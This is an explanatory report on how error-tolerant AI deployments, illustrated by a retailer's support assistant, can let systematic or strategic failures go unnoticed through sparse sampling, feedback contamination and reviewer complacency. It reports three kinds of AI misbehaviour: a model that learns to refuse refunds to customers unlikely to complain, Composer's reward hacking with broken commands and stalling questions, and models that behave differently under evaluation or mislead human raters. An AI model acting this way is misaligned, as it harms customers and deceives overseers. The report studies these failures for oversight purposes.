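# Do error-tolerant deployments let AI misbehavior go unnoticed?

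## What is an error-tolerant deployment, and what could it hide?

An error-tolerant deployment is a use of artificial intelligence (AI) whose operator accepts a steady rate of mistakes because each one does little harm or is easy to reverse. Social media companies moderate posts this way, since a moderator can restore a post that the software took down by mistake. Other examples are recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed, and the language models that now answer customers for many firms. Uses such as dosing a patient are not error-tolerant, because one wrong output may do irreversible harm.

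It is usually sensible to accept mistakes that have minor consequences. But an operator who expects some wrong outputs every day has little reason to look closely at any of them, and so could miss errors that share a cause or result from something the model learned to do in training.

### A support assistant that is wrong 5% of the time

Suppose an online retailer runs a support assistant that handles a million conversations a month and gets 5% of them wrong. That is 50,000 conversations a month with errors about things like delivery dates and refunds. The 5% is the retailer's tolerated error rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs it accepts without investigating. The volume is realistic, since VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Fin, an assistant from the software company Intercom, was handling over two million conversations a week.

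The retailer has decent reasons to accept 5%. A customer who gets a wrong answer can write again, and a human agent can still issue the refund a week late. Human agents make mistakes too. Checking everything would also cost more than it saved. At two minutes per conversation, reading a million a month would take about 33,000 hours, or about 200 full-time reviewers. So the retailer settles for a low inspection rate, which is the share of outputs that a person or an automated grader examines. At a rate of 1%, 990,000 of the million conversations go unexamined.

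### Three kinds of failure

The 50,000 wrong conversations may have very different origins.

A random error is a mistake that shares no cause or pattern with other mistakes. For example, the assistant misreads a mistyped order number and reports on the wrong parcel, then an hour later makes an unrelated mistake about a gift card.

A systematic failure is a large number of wrong outputs that share one cause, such as a bug, a bias or a badly chosen training reward. Say the retailer extends its return period for shoes from 30 days to 60, but the assistant still uses the old help page. If 4,000 customers ask about returning shoes in a month, the assistant tells all of them that they have 30 days.

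A strategic failure is misbehavior that depends on who is affected, or on whether anyone is likely to notice, because this selectivity benefits the model. Suppose the retailer trains the assistant on a score that rises when refund costs fall and drops when customers complain. Customers who write in halting English seldom complain about a refusal, while customers who mention a lawyer usually do. That training could teach the assistant to refuse valid refunds to the first group and grant them to the second. A pattern of behavior that raised the score is enough to meet the definition, even without malice or a conscious plan. The definition also covers a model that behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

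How much of a model's error is scatter and how much is a consistent lean is something researchers can measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split the error in two:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the model's tendency to give the same wrong answer each time, and variance is its inconsistency from one try to the next. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The authors expect advanced systems to fail on hard tasks in ways that resemble industrial accidents, with less risk that they steadily pursue a wrong goal. This finding is evidence against expecting much strategic failure.

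The result applies only partly to customer support. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error as models grew, so the remaining errors were more consistent, and much support work consists of easy questions. The tests also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers specify the training objective badly, this mismatch would account for most of the error as models improve, and a score based on refund costs and complaints is a badly specified objective. Their split between bias and variance also does not quite match the three kinds above. If a model always misreads one rare product code, the error is bias in their sense, but it counts here as random error if no other conversation shares the cause.

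### Counting what a check catches

Suppose the retailer now buys an automated grader that checks every conversation and flags the ones it classifies as wrong. The counts for one month are as follows.

| | Actually wrong | Actually right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Not flagged | 20,000 | 940,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of a system's actions that were correct, which here is 30,000 out of 40,000, or 75%. Recall is the share of the items needing action that the system acted on, which here is 30,000 out of 50,000, or 60%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are of a given kind. Here, the prevalence of wrong conversations is 5%.

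Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. This grader judges 97% of conversations correctly, but a grader that flagged nothing would judge 95% correctly. Recall also has a weakness, because it averages over every kind of error. If the grader checks answers against the same outdated help page, it passes all 4,000 wrong answers about shoes, which are counted among the 20,000 misses without making the table look unusual.

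The remaining measure is detection lag, the time between when a failure starts and when someone notices it. If the shoe policy changed in March and a manager spotted the problem in June, the lag was three months. Detection lag doesn't include any further time it takes to find the cause.

### How a deployed model is retrained

The developer of a deployed language model collects production traffic, the system's real conversations or decisions, and trains a new version on some of it. The model does not usually learn while it talks to customers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that ChatGPT's training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers written by people or models. It then moves to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses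 more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and has experimented with adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

People cannot rate every response a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the whole cycle at Meta, where a team took chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 generations. The team logs conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and thins out near-duplicates. Annotators then compare alternative replies to the same message. From their choices the team trains a reward model with the loss

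L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where x is the conversation so far, y_c the reply the annotator chose, y_r the one the annotator rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean an even chance that an annotator would prefer either reply, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training lowers the loss by pushing chosen replies above rejected ones. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If annotators prefer a confident wrong answer, the reward model learns to score confident wrong answers highly.

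Ordinary users' reactions provide less information. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people gave Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and all other messages in the training set counted as zero, whether they were wrong or just unremarkable. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the person kept chatting, to help select training examples.

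Support companies run the same kind of loop. Fin trains its models on de-identified data from past conversations, and Intercom built its reinforcement learning around whether customers' issues were really resolved, according to VentureBeat.

### Two claims, and the case against them

The first claim to test is that tolerating errors hides failures that follow a pattern. The retailer watches a total, so 4,000 wrong answers about shoes could go unnoticed in a total of 50,000, as could a few thousand refunds refused to people who will not complain.

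The second claim is that feedback then spreads those failures. A customer who believes the 30-day answer closes the chat, the software records the issue as resolved, and the conversation becomes training material for the next model. This is an example of feedback contamination, in which faulty ratings, labels or model outputs from a deployment enter later training. Either claim can be true without the other, because a failure might stay hidden for a year without reaching the training data, and a known fault might still enter it.

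A serious argument against both is that error-tolerant deployments are about the safest place for AI to go wrong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made it precise in a 2021 post, "Low-stakes alignment". He calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. The developer can then keep collecting data and retraining the model, and retraining will correct any misbehavior before the damage adds up. Nobody has to foresee every strange situation, because the model can do badly in a new one for a while and then adapt.

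Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate the mathematics. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the model's total shortfall against a fully aligned system stays within a constant multiple of

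ρ × k × √T

The bound grows with the square root of T, so a hundred times as many conversations allow only ten times the total loss, or a tenth of the average loss per conversation. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for simple (convex) learning problems, but applying them to neural networks is a plausible extrapolation.

The product ρk has to be small, but operators who call their errors cheap are usually thinking only of ρ. If the worst single conversation costs $20 and the retailer retrains once a month, ρk is $20 million. Retraining every five hours would reduce it to about $140,000.

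*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the coding company Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals and ships a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. They acknowledge that the model exploits flaws in the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers then began counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and Cursor caught this through monitoring. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempted cheat "essentially becomes a bug report".

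Developers defend gradual release on similar grounds. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI advances in steps, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In 2022, after two years of giving developers access to its models, OpenAI had already reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, which it probably would not have learned from laboratory testing alone.

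All of these arguments depend on someone being able, at some point, to tell good outputs from bad. The mathematical bound assumes a perfect training objective. Jackson and colleagues qualify their argument with "If our reward truly captures what users want". A pessimistic essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, accepts that trial and error would probably be enough for alignment "so long as we can see the problems", and argues that the danger lies in the cases where people can't.

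Buhl and colleagues are the most explicit about what the premise requires. They expect random errors in human judgments to cancel out over training, so their concern is systematic errors, and they consider good human input one of the hardest parts of their plan. They also consider a model that misbehaves only where the reward signal cannot catch it. In response, they assume the worst about every remaining error and choose a setting where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. Their design tolerates some errors but evaluates every output, a second protection that most commercial deployments lack.

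The retailer checks one conversation in a hundred and relies on customers' reactions to catch errors in the rest. Customers notice when a parcel never arrives, but a customer who is told "30 days" has no way of knowing that the answer should have been 60. More frequent retraining does not shorten k for a failure like that, because no correction enters the data.

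## How can a systematic failure hide inside an accepted error rate?

The retailer's support assistant still handles a million conversations a month and gets 5% of them wrong. Suppose the retailer cuts its checking budget, so that staff read 2,000 randomly chosen conversations a month instead of 10,000. Then a faulty update makes the assistant take purchase dates from customers' messages instead of the order records, and read every date month first. When a customer in Ireland writes 03/04 for 3 April, the assistant reads it as 4 March, treats the 30-day return period as over, and refuses a valid return.

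The fault spoils 2,000 conversations a month, which raises the true error rate from 5% to 5.2%. We assume for now that any reviewer who reads one of these conversations recognizes the mistake.

### Why the total barely moves

In a month without the fault, reviewers can expect 100 errors in their 2,000 conversations, but by chance they may count 91 one month and 108 the next. The standard error measures this scatter. Score each conversation 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the true error rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

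SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/2,000) ≈ 0.0049, or 0.49 percentage points

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that AI developers report the standard error alongside every test score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, so a retailer that measures 5% knows only that the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%. That range is too wide to reveal a rise of 0.2 points. Even the old budget of 10,000 reviews gave a standard error of 0.22 points, which is larger than the rise.

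To design a check that would catch the fault, the retailer first picks a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm it will accept in a month when nothing has changed. At the usual 5%, it raises an alarm when the measured rate is more than 1.96 standard errors away from the old one. It also picks a level of power, the chance that a real rise sets off the alarm. For 80% power, the new rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the alarm line, because a normally distributed measurement has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its true value. The rise δ therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

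δ = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ² = 7.84 × 0.0475/0.002² ≈ 93,000

At 2,000 reviews a month, that would take almost four years. An alarm based on a single month's reviews would go off in about 7% of months, barely above its 5% false alarm rate.

The figure is slightly too low. The fuller formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, allows for the larger variance at 5.2% and gives about 94,300. Both calculations assume that the retailer knows its old error rate exactly. If it also has to estimate that rate from a sample, it needs about 190,000 reviews from before the update and another 190,000 from after it.

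### Sorting the errors by kind

The fault still almost always appears in the sample. At a rate of 0.2%, each month's sample of 2,000 reviewed conversations contains four cases on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.998 to the power of 2,000, or about 2%, and in nine months out of ten it contains at least two.

Suppose 40 of the usual 100 errors concern store policy, and only one is a valid return refused as too late. How finely the reviewers label errors then determines what the retailer can see.

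| Count in 2,000 reviews | Usual number | With the fault | Usual scatter (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 100 | 104 | 9.7 |
| Errors about store policy | 40 | 44 | 6.3 |
| Valid returns refused as too late | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |

Luck alone would produce five or more wrongful refusals in about one month in 270. The same four conversations don't stand out under the broad label "store policy", and their connection is completely hidden if four reviewers each tick "wrong" on one of them and never compare notes.

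Financial auditors also work with a tolerated error rate, but PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US regulator's standard on audit sampling, requires them to consider the nature and cause of the deviations they find as well as their frequency. An intentional irregularity normally calls for a wider inquiry than an honest error does, even if the total is within tolerance. A retailer that checks only whether the total is near 5% skips this step, so the tolerance can hide a fault that its own reviewers have already found.

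### When the fault falls on one group

Ireland accounts for 2% of the retailer's customers and 20,000 conversations a month. The date fault causes errors in another 10% of those conversations, raising the error rate there from 5% to 15%.

In stratified sampling, the retailer divides conversations into groups and draws a set number from each. A draw of 200 Irish conversations should contain 30 errors instead of the usual 10. The usual count varies by only about three, so chance alone would almost never produce 30. NIST's formula suggests that even 53 reviews would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, although its approximation is rough for samples that small. Auditors use the same method, and *AS 2315* notes that dividing items into similar groups can reduce the sample they need. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the retailer has to weight each group by its real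 share of conversations.

The ordinary sample of 2,000 already includes about 40 Irish conversations, with six errors where there would usually be two. Six errors would be suspicious if the retailer were checking only this group, but if it compares 50 groups of this size, there is an even chance that at least one will show six or more by luck. Reviewing 200 conversations from each group would be enough to tell a real problem from luck, but that would take 10,000 reviews, as many as the old budget allowed. With 2,000 reviews a month, the retailer can cover only ten groups a month and needs five months to cover all 50, so a failure could go undetected for months longer.

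This depends on choosing the right groups. If the retailer divides its conversations by product instead of country, every group shows an error rate of around 5.2% and the fault stays hidden. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) describes this problem in systems that read medical scans. Larger groups of cases dominate the overall score, so a system can do badly on an unrecognized subset without anyone noticing. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

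They also tried three ways of finding such subsets: having experts list likely subgroups in advance, having auditors look for patterns among the errors, and having software cluster similar cases without labels. Simple clustering helped, which is encouraging for an operator who doesn't know where to look. But the subsets that caused trouble tended to be rare, poorly labeled or hard to tell apart, and an operator is least likely to have listed those. Standard practice still relies on recorded attributes such as age and sex, according to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), which tests software that infers the groups instead.

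### Faults that never appear in the sample

A fault that affects fewer people may not turn up in the reviews at all. If its rate is p, the chance that n random reviews contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so n reviews without a case rule out only rates above that level, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For the retailer, 3/2,000 is 0.15%, so a month of reviews that finds no cases of some fault is compatible with up to 1,500 cases a month. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when other surgeons were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. An example in the auditors' standard follows the same rule. An auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may be satisfied that the true rate is below 5%, which is 3/60.

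*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists also apply the rule within subgroups such as age bands. The limits are much looser for these smaller groups. If the 40 Irish conversations in the retailer's sample contained no case of a fault, the fault could still affect 7.5% of Irish conversations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn about rarer behavior without reading millions of outputs. The researchers estimate the probability that each test query will produce a given bad behavior. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases, which let the researchers forecast risks at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. But they have to specify the behavior first, so the method is little help with a fault that nobody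 has thought of.

### Why one model's mistakes do not average out

If the retailer employed a thousand human agents instead, each would handle about a thousand conversations a month. An agent who misread Irish dates would mishandle about two of them, and most other agents would read those dates correctly. Every copy of the assistant runs the same model, so every customer who writes the day first can get the same wrong answer.

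A formula shows how much this matters. Let c be the average correlation between errors in any two conversations. The variance of the error rate over n conversations is then

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)c]

If errors are independent, c is zero and the variance approaches zero as n grows. The retailer's monthly total would stay within about 430 of 50,000 in 95% of months. If c is just 0.001, the variance never falls below 0.001 × p(1 − p), and the total can vary by about 13,500 either way. The total number of minor mistakes is therefore predictable at high volume only if the mistakes are largely unrelated.

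Even with correlation, a properly random sample gives a fair estimate of that month's error rate. But correlation causes trouble when reviewers read related conversations together, such as everything from one afternoon. Miller measured the effect on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. At that ratio, the retailer's 2,000 reviews would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

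Using a second model to check the first catches fewer errors than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

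Voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the contrast with human workers. Multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong option, so people tend to choose the same wrong answer too. Human agents also share training manuals, and an outdated manual would mislead all thousand of them. A model's errors are not all shared either, since Hägele and colleagues found plenty of inconsistency between attempts. When errors do have a common cause, their similarity makes the pattern easier to recognize, and a single repair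 stops them all.

### When behavior depends on the check

So far the assistant has made the same mistakes whether or not anyone was going to read the conversation. When that is true, random sampling guarantees a fair estimate. It is true for the retailer as long as staff pick conversations at random after they have ended, because nothing in a conversation then indicates whether someone will read it.

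Suppose the retailer decides that scripted test conversations are cheaper. The assistant gets 5% of the tests wrong and 8% of its real conversations. The expected result of testing is 5%, so the estimate is too low by

8% − 5% = 3 percentage points

The number of tests doesn't appear in this calculation. Increasing it from 2,000 to 200,000 narrows the 95% interval from about 4–6% to 4.9–5.1%, which makes the retailer much more confident in the same wrong figure.

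Hospitals have had this problem with human staff. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and secret observation of handwashing at a hospital in Taiwan. In 3,047 matched pairs of observations, staff cleaned their hands 78% of the time when observed openly and 55% of the time when observed secretly. Open observation also produced the wrong ranking, with nurses well ahead of physicians (84% against 68%), while under secret observation nurses were slightly behind (54% against 57%). Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so some of the gap may come from who was observing.

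*Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far language models' own values bias their answers. In a task called Donation Bet, adding a note that the exchange was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. Such a note is a much more explicit signal than an ordinary check, and without it most models rarely mentioned being tested. However, models may be able to recognize a test without being told. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labeled 99 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. This shows that the model can tell the two apart, though a model could do so without acting on the difference.

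A sample can also be misleading because of who gets into it, and the arithmetic is similar. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults who had had a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by only about 4. They write the error of any sample as

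Error = d × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample, σ the standard deviation of the quantity measured, and d the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. Random selection keeps d close to zero. If reviewed conversations are slightly less likely to be wrong than the rest, so that d is −0.005, the retailer's 2,000 reviews understate a 5% error rate by 2.4 points. They are then worth no more than 80 conversations drawn at random.

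### What the calculations assume

An operator could avoid sampling error altogether by having software grade every conversation. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true error rate and the one that an imperfect grader reports:

Reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The retailer's automated grader catches 60% of wrong conversations (its true positive rate, or TPR) and mistakenly flags about 1% of right ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). It would report an error rate of 4.0% before the date fault and 4.12% after it. Over a million conversations, chance would shift that rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, so the rise would stand out.

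A rise of 0.12 points in the error rate would stand out if nothing else changed. But Williams and colleagues found that in ChatGPT's traffic, the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than it did when a new model arrived, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A retailer could easily attribute the extra 0.12 points to the Christmas rush.

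The calculations also depend on every affected customer appearing in the records. The PCAOB warns auditors that checking recorded debts cannot reveal unrecorded ones. Similarly, a customer who gives up before the chat begins leaves no conversation to review.

Most importantly, they assume that a reviewer who sees the fault will recognize it. Feng and colleagues estimate a grader's recall from a small set of human-labeled conversations, but the grader could still miss every instance of a particular fault, and people miss errors too. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognize a misstatement.

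The date fault is easy to miss in this way because an American reviewer who sees 03/04 in a customer's message also reads it as March 4. The return looks late, so the reviewer marks the refusal as correct. All four cases in the monthly sample pass, and if the same staff reviewed 93,000 conversations, about 186 cases with this fault would pass.

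## Do people who check AI outputs notice what is wrong?

The American reviewer who approves the wrongful refusal of an Irish return has read the conversation and still missed the fault. This problem differs from that of the 998,000 conversations nobody read that month, and from that of the ones a bored reviewer skimmed. The common complaint that nobody inspects AI outputs closely doesn't distinguish between the three. More reviews help when nobody looked, and better working conditions help when someone looked carelessly, but neither does much about a fault that is invisible in the output itself.

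### How often anyone looks

The user is the only reader of most outputs, and users seldom report what they think. People gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. If the retailer's customers rated conversations at that rate, the 2,000 people affected by the date fault would leave about two ratings a month in total.

People who do give ratings may not spend long on them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, warn that the crowdsourced ratings companies use to train and advertise models often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

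Even people asked to correct an AI's output let more errors through when correcting them is extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labeled as AI-generated. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if the fix took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI. A review tool that accepts an answer with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it probably has the same effect.

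### Complacency and bias

Psychologists studied this question long before language models, mostly in people who supervised automated equipment. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, distinguishes automation complacency from automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A support agent who checks the assistant's conversations in between answering customers is in that position.

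Automation bias is the tendency to put too much weight on an automated system's advice. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (errors of omission). Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners.

Recent experiments find large differences between groups and tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people had to identify something, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the American public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases (143 switches), and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9% (20 switches). Those rates are fairly low, but the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas most reviewers see the AI's output first. The experiment also measured only errors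 of commission, in which people follow wrong advice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions for which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people its two leading answers made them much more accurate where the model was right, but gave no meaningful benefit where it was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer adopted it more often than not. An operator who employs reviewers to catch the model's mistakes needs them most on those 76 questions.

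### Why people miss rare faults

People are also more likely to miss things when they are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools in a mock version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also subject to this "low-prevalence effect".

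Some of these misses are mistaken button presses. After a long run of images without a target, people press "absent" too quickly, and in easy searches they catch the mistake if they have a chance to correct it. Chen and Howe report that in difficult searches, neither a chance to correct the answer nor an enforced delay solves the problem.

In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. Without help, they missed 32% of the letters. In 17.8% of the images that contained a letter, they never looked at it. In another 14% or so, they looked at the letter and still answered that it was absent. Telling people to search more thoroughly would at best prevent the misses in which they never looked at the letter.

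Boredom seems to be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people 1,420 searches each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether their thoughts had been on the task. People missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for more than half of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The participants worked online for a flat £12, so their minds may have wandered more than a professional's would.

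How often people spot a target depends on how rare that particular kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%.

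The date fault affects 0.2% of the retailer's conversations, which makes it slightly more common than the rarest group in the game. Reviewers who performed like the players would notice between one and four of the four cases in a monthly sample. If they noticed only one, the count of wrongly refused returns would rise from one to two instead of to five, and a retailer that sorted its errors by kind would still see nothing unusual. This estimate extrapolates from pictures to text. A reviewer who reads a whole conversation at least reads the faulty sentence, whereas a searcher can fail to look at part of an image.

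### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether training language models on human approval makes their wrong answers harder to catch. They used reinforcement learning on two models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

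They then paid people to judge 250 outputs on each task from before and after this training, with bonuses for correct judgments. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
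| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Careless checking does not explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Mistakes in the later outputs were harder to spot. The reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote.

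These results now need to be read with caution. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll re-examined the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models had no story text to check answers against, so training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

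The critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original effect disappeared. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect in the programming task, where it was milder.

The original authors replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said many companies also truncate inputs to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters who don't have time to check a long article.

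This is a weak defense of the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead, because a developer who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would fix the problem. But it describes some error-tolerant deployments fairly well. A rater who sees the retailer's chats but not its order records also cannot tell whether a date is correct, and so cannot reward the model for getting it right. Even the critics accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products.

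Their objections concern how the model became persuasive, not whether evaluators missed errors. Even before the disputed training, experienced readers who had the source text, a financial incentive and three minutes per question approved more than 40% of wrong answers. Each question had only two possible answers, so evaluators who guessed would have approved about 50%.

More recent work suggests that an explanation from a language model can make this worse. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI-generated answers: the source document, selected passages from it, and an explanation written by a language model. People who got the explanation caught fewer errors. They also accepted more of the answers and placed more trust in the AI that produced them, though they did not say they trusted the explanation more than the other aids.

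In software, passing tests can mislead reviewers just as a persuasive explanation can. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written programs, concludes that AI-written tests often run without errors but detect fewer faults than tests written by people. Programmers' confidence is also a poor guide. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a 2023 controlled study by Perry and colleagues, in which developers with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

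### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy for careless looking is to plant known faults among the real items. Airport security agencies in many countries do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues showed 102 students 250 ordinary images and 50 extra ones, and revealed the right answer after each extra image. For about half of the students, the extra images all contained a target and were spread among the ordinary ones. The other students saw the extra images as a block in the middle, and 25 of these images contained a target. Both groups found more of the rare targets than they did without the extra images, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

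The benefit depends on planting the same kind of fault that people need to catch. In a second experiment, 67 students searched for two different letters while the researchers planted only one of them, and detection of the other did not improve. This may be because, according to the eye-tracking data, planted targets drew people's eyes toward similar shapes without making them examine more of the image. A retailer that plants rude replies among its review samples should therefore expect its staff to get better at spotting rude replies, but probably not misread dates. The retailer can't plant misread dates until it knows that the fault exists.

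Planted faults may also just make people more willing to report a problem. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of labor in simulated breast screening. In one, two people examined every image. In the other, one person examined each image, but the researchers planted enough targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. Both experiments were small, with 14 initial observers each.

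Earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues had a similar result. They inserted ten blocks of 40 images, in which half the images had targets, into a long search in which only 2% did. People then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but raised more false alarms. Later studies of cervical-cancer screeners and baggage screeners found that they also got better at telling targets from non-targets. The effect of each block wears off within a few dozen images, so an operator would have to keep inserting new blocks.

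Extra false alarms are a serious problem in cancer screening, where each one may lead to a biopsy. For the retailer, a false alarm means that a second person spends two minutes checking a conversation that turns out to be fine. Error-tolerant deployments can therefore accept reviewers who flag too much, which makes planting faults more worthwhile there than in a hospital.

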